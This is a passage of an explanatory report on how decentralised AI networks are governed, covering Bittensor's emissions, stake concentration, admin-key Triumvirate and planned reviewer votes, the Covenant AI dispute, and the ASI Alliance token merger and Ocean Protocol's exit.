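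The money comes from emissions, new tokens that the network creates with every block. The supply of TAO is capped at 21 million, and Fortune (2025) reported that the rate of issue halved for the first time in December 2025. In early 2025, miners and validators each received 41% of a subnet's emissions and the owner received 18%.

A miner's pay depends on the scores validators give it. For each miner, the network takes the median score, weighted by the validators' stake, and lowers any higher score to that median. A validator with 51% of the stake in a subnet always sets the median, so it can cut any miner's pay to nothing by scoring that miner zero.

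Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how emissions were divided among the subnets. Since then the division has depended on where people stake or trade, so holders can direct emissions to a subnet by staking TAO in it. This resembles a continuous token vote on funding, but the holders don't choose the formula. According to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*, a change in July 2026 sharply reduced emissions to subnets that fall below a certain level of demand. Another in October let each subnet's owner choose how emissions are split within it and take up to 33% of them.

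Bittensor has no single model for its members to govern. Each subnet's team decides what to build, as Covenant AI did with its 72-billion-parameter model, and where to keep the weights. Under rules introduced in July 2026, people who lock enough of a subnet's own token can take ownership of it. The new owner would receive the owner's income, but any model files on the old team's machines would stay there.

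### How concentrated the stake was

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured stake in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held enough stake for a 51% majority.

These figures include miners, who may need little stake to do their work. Among validators alone, the richest 1% of wallets held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. A validator's wallet also combines the tokens of everyone who has staked with it, so the figures are a better guide to who controls the scores than to who owns the TAO.

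Lui and Sun also found that miners' income correlated more strongly with their stake (0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with their quality scores (0.1 to 0.3). They conclude that the network rewards wealth more than good work. The correlation with stake could also arise because successful miners who keep their earnings end up with more stake. The researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Their data stop the day before Bittensor changed how it divides emissions among subnets.

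One proposed remedy is to cap the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile, but a large holder could get around this by using several wallets.

Bittensor allocated no TAO to founders or investors in advance, according to Blockworks. Early backers still built up large holdings. Fortune (2024) reported that the investment firm Polychain, which helped start the project, held about $200 million of TAO.

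### From a Senate to no vote

Large stakeholders used to have a formal vote on changes to the network. Bittensor's *Governance*, as it stood in December 2024, described a system in which the Triumvirate, three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, made proposals and the Senate, made up of large validators, voted on them. A proposal took effect only if more than half of the senators approved it and a member of the Triumvirate then closed the vote.

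To join the Senate, a validator needed more than 2% of all stake, including stake that other holders had placed with it. The Senate was limited to 12 seats, and when all were full, a validator could replace the senator with the least stake by having more. Each senator had one vote. Ordinary holders could influence the result only by moving their stake to a validator they agreed with.

The Senate could formally stop a proposal, but it could not make one or force the Triumvirate to carry one out. Its veto may also have been incomplete. According to the September 2025 release notes for *Spec Version 320*, the Triumvirate was expected to adjust a limit on subnet settings "via sudo call, as needed" (sudo is Bittensor's name for its admin key). In an undated podcast summarised in TAO Daily's *Is Bittensor Actually Decentralized?*, people from the project said the Senate was less effective than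 it should be and that they wanted to close the gap between what the community thinks and what happens on the blockchain.

Bittensor has since removed the Senate. The mid-2026 version of Bittensor's *Governance* says that developers deleted the code for Senate votes and that "there is no on-chain voting today". The Triumvirate holds the admin key, and two of its three members can use it. Blockworks reaches the same conclusion from the network's code, although its filing still lists senators among the project's leaders. Bittensor's *Senator's Guide to BTCLI*, last edited in March 2026, still gives the commands for Senate votes. An auditor who relied on the filing or the guide would wrongly count senators as current voters.

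An automated system now builds each software upgrade, tries it on two test networks and submits it for approval. According to Bittensor's *Release process*, nothing changes on the main network until two members of the Triumvirate sign. Anyone can rebuild the software from the published code and check that the result is identical. This is a good safeguard against secret changes, but it doesn't give anyone outside the Triumvirate a say.

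Blockworks also reports that the Rao Foundation, where Steeves is now a core developer, runs the computers that add blocks to the chain. The public does not know who holds the Triumvirate's three seats. Bittensor therefore has both of the table's warning signs about who can act without a vote: anonymous key-holders and a shared employer.

This arrangement is defensible in a young network. Bittensor lists 11 upgrades for July and August 2026 alone. One August upgrade apparently made it cheaper to take over a subnet, and the next one reversed that. A week-long vote would have left the mistake in place longer. But the episode also shows that a software change can affect who owns a subnet, and the owners had no vote on it.

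### The planned replacement

Bittensor intends to replace the admin key with a procedure in two stages. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, sets out these steps:

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change.
2. The three members of the Triumvirate have seven days to vote. Two votes in favour send the change to the next stage. Two votes against, or no decision in time, end it.
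3. Up to 32 reviewers can vote during a delay that starts at 24 hours and grows to at most two days as objections come in. If 75% are in favour, the change takes effect at once. If 51% are against, it is dead.
4. If neither happens, the change takes effect when the delay ends.

Sixteen reviewers would be the accounts with the most stake. The other 16 would be the owners of the subnets with the highest-priced tokens, excluding subnets less than 180 days old. The seats would be reassigned by the same criteria every 60 days. Wealth would determine who gets a seat, but each reviewer would have one vote.

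With 32 reviewers, 17 have to object to block a change. If 16 vote against it, 10 vote for it and six don't vote, the change takes effect, although 62% of those who voted opposed it. The 16 subnet owners could not block a change that hurt them unless they persuaded someone from the other group. They could block it on their own if one account had a seat in both groups, because there would then be only 31 reviewers, and 16 is 51.6% of 31.

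The stake seats depend on a moving average, which makes it harder to buy a seat for a single vote. If 0.02 is the weight given to each new reading, as the documentation seems to mean, the average *A* changes with current stake *s* as follows:

$$A_{\text{new}} = 0.98\,A + 0.02\,s$$

The network would take about seven readings a day, and an account would need about 30 days of readings to qualify. New stake would count for half its value after about five days and for nearly all of it after a month. This would keep out someone who borrows tokens for an hour, though not someone who buys early and waits. A large holder could also try for several seats by dividing their stake among accounts.

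Reviewers could not propose anything, and they could not remove a member of the Triumvirate on their own. A proposer would have to submit the removal and two Triumvirate members would have to approve it, so two members who supported each other could stay as long as they liked. Proposers would get their places through the same procedure.

An earlier design gave the reviewers more power over the Triumvirate. Bittensor described it in a roadmap of February 2026, and TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* gives the same one-hour starting delay. Here are the two versions, assuming 32 different reviewers:

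| Feature | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Objections needed to cancel | 9 of 16 in either group | 17 of 32 |
| Approvals needed to skip the delay | 11 of 16 in either group | 24 of 32 |
| Delay if nobody objects | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Longest delay without cancelling | About 11 days | 2 days |
| Replacing the Triumvirate | Each group can replace one member every six months | Needs the Triumvirate's approval |

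The 11 days come from a rule that doubled the delay with each objection, so eight objections in one group would have extended a one-hour delay to 256 hours. The later version improves on this by giving people a full day to notice a change and making it harder to rush one through. But it also makes changes harder to stop, and the Triumvirate is no longer accountable to the reviewers.

The second stage would do nothing until the reviewers' seats were filled. An account needs about 30 days of readings to qualify, so the Triumvirate might be the only check for the first month unless the network began taking readings before the launch.

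### Whether the new system is running

As of autumn 2026, Bittensor has not put this system into use. The confusion comes from a preview copy of Bittensor's *Governance*, which described the system as "live as of June 24th, 2026". The page's last edit was on 19 June, five days before that date, so the text was probably prepared for a launch that didn't happen.

Other evidence supports this reading. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that Steeves had promised in May to deliver the new system in the summer. A note dated 11 June in Taostats' *Governance* said the code was unfinished and had not reached even the first test network. In August, Bittensor's plan still carried a warning that the system was not in use. Late that month, in *Runtime 452 (proposed)*, the Rao Foundation asked each member of the Triumvirate to sign an upgrade, which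 would make little sense if the admin key had gone. The project's list of upgrades has no entry for the new system.

In June 2026, Steeves published a roadmap that aims for full decentralisation by about December 2027, according to Blockworks. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* describes the project's core direction as deliberately not yet decentralised. Steeves points out that anyone can start a subnet or mine without permission, and that 128 teams run subnets. These are real freedoms to take part in the network, but they don't let the teams decide its rules.

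The founders came closest to defeat in May, when holders objected strongly to a plan to abolish the income they earn by staking on the network's central "root" subnet. In July the team instead turned this income into a share in baskets of subnet tokens that validators choose. The holders clearly had influence, but nobody outvoted the founders, who also chose the compromise.

### What the rules can settle about Covenant AI

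Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 and made accusations against Steeves, which he denied. Readers can settle part of this dispute by checking the network's rules, which show who had the power to act against a subnet.

Two months earlier, Bittensor's roadmap had described the Triumvirate as trusted developers appointed by the Opentensor Foundation who had held their keys since early in the project. Two of them could use the admin key. TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s Spec 401 Upgrade Removes Friction for New Subnet Builders* describes how they used their powers to upgrade the network around the time of the dispute. Three people whom Covenant had not chosen could therefore change the rules its income from emissions depended on.

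A large holder could also have hurt a subnet without using the admin key. Since December 2025, a subnet's share of emissions had depended on how much TAO people moved into or out of it, so withdrawing a large stake would have reduced the income of everyone working on it.

The rules don't show that Steeves controlled the Triumvirate. He had stepped down as chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation in February, according to Blockworks. He kept presenting plans for the network, which suggests that he still had a lot of influence, but he could do that without holding a key. Since the key-holders' names are secret, outsiders can't check whether he is one of them or gives them instructions.

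An auditor could narrow the dispute by listing every use of the admin key in early 2026 and checking which ones affected Covenant's subnets. The blockchain records these uses and large movements of stake, but the auditor would need messages and witnesses to learn about private pressure or the reasons for a transaction. The most important question is who holds the key. Publishing the holders' names would answer it without changing the network's software, though it could expose them to threats.

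### The ASI Alliance's merger vote

The Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance did ask its token holders to vote. The alliance began in March 2024, when the leaders of three projects proposed combining their tokens. SingularityNET runs a marketplace for AI services, Fetch.ai makes software agents, and Ocean Protocol makes tools for sharing and selling data. Fetch.ai's token, FET, would become the new ASI token, and holders of the other two could exchange theirs at fixed rates. Token holders approved the merger in April, and the exchange opened in July.

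| Old token | Total supply | New tokens for each old one | Share of the new supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FET (Fetch.ai) | 1,153 million | 1 | 43.8% |
| AGIX (SingularityNET) | 2,000 million | 0.433350 | 32.9% |
| OCEAN (Ocean Protocol) | 1,410 million | 0.433226 | 23.2% |

The last column, which assumes that everyone exchanges their tokens, shows that the merger also changed the electorate. Before the merger, each token's holders controlled any token vote on their own project. In a vote by the new token, any two of the three groups could outvote the third, so each would have a Banzhaf power of 1/3 if it voted as a bloc.

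Token holders decided whether to accept a finished plan, including exchange rates that the leaders had set. They did not choose who would run the alliance or vote on what AI systems it would build. The three foundations remained separate organisations with their own staff and money, so merging the tokens did not give holders control of any model.

Because the founders wanted the proposal to pass, its approval is also weak evidence that token holders are in control. To judge how freely the holders decided, an auditor would need to know how many tokens were cast in each vote and how many of those belonged to the foundations, their staff and early investors. The auditor should also ask what the leaders would have done if they had lost.

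On 9 October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation announced that it had withdrawn its directors from the ASI Alliance and given up its membership. It apparently did this without asking token holders, although a vote had approved the merger that brought Ocean in. By Ocean's account, holders had already exchanged about 81% of all OCEAN for the alliance's token by then.

Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of exchanging and selling tokens meant for its community, and Ocean denied any wrongdoing. The blockchain can show which accounts exchanged and moved the tokens, but a court would have to decide whether Ocean was entitled to sell them, because that depends on who owned them and what Ocean had promised.
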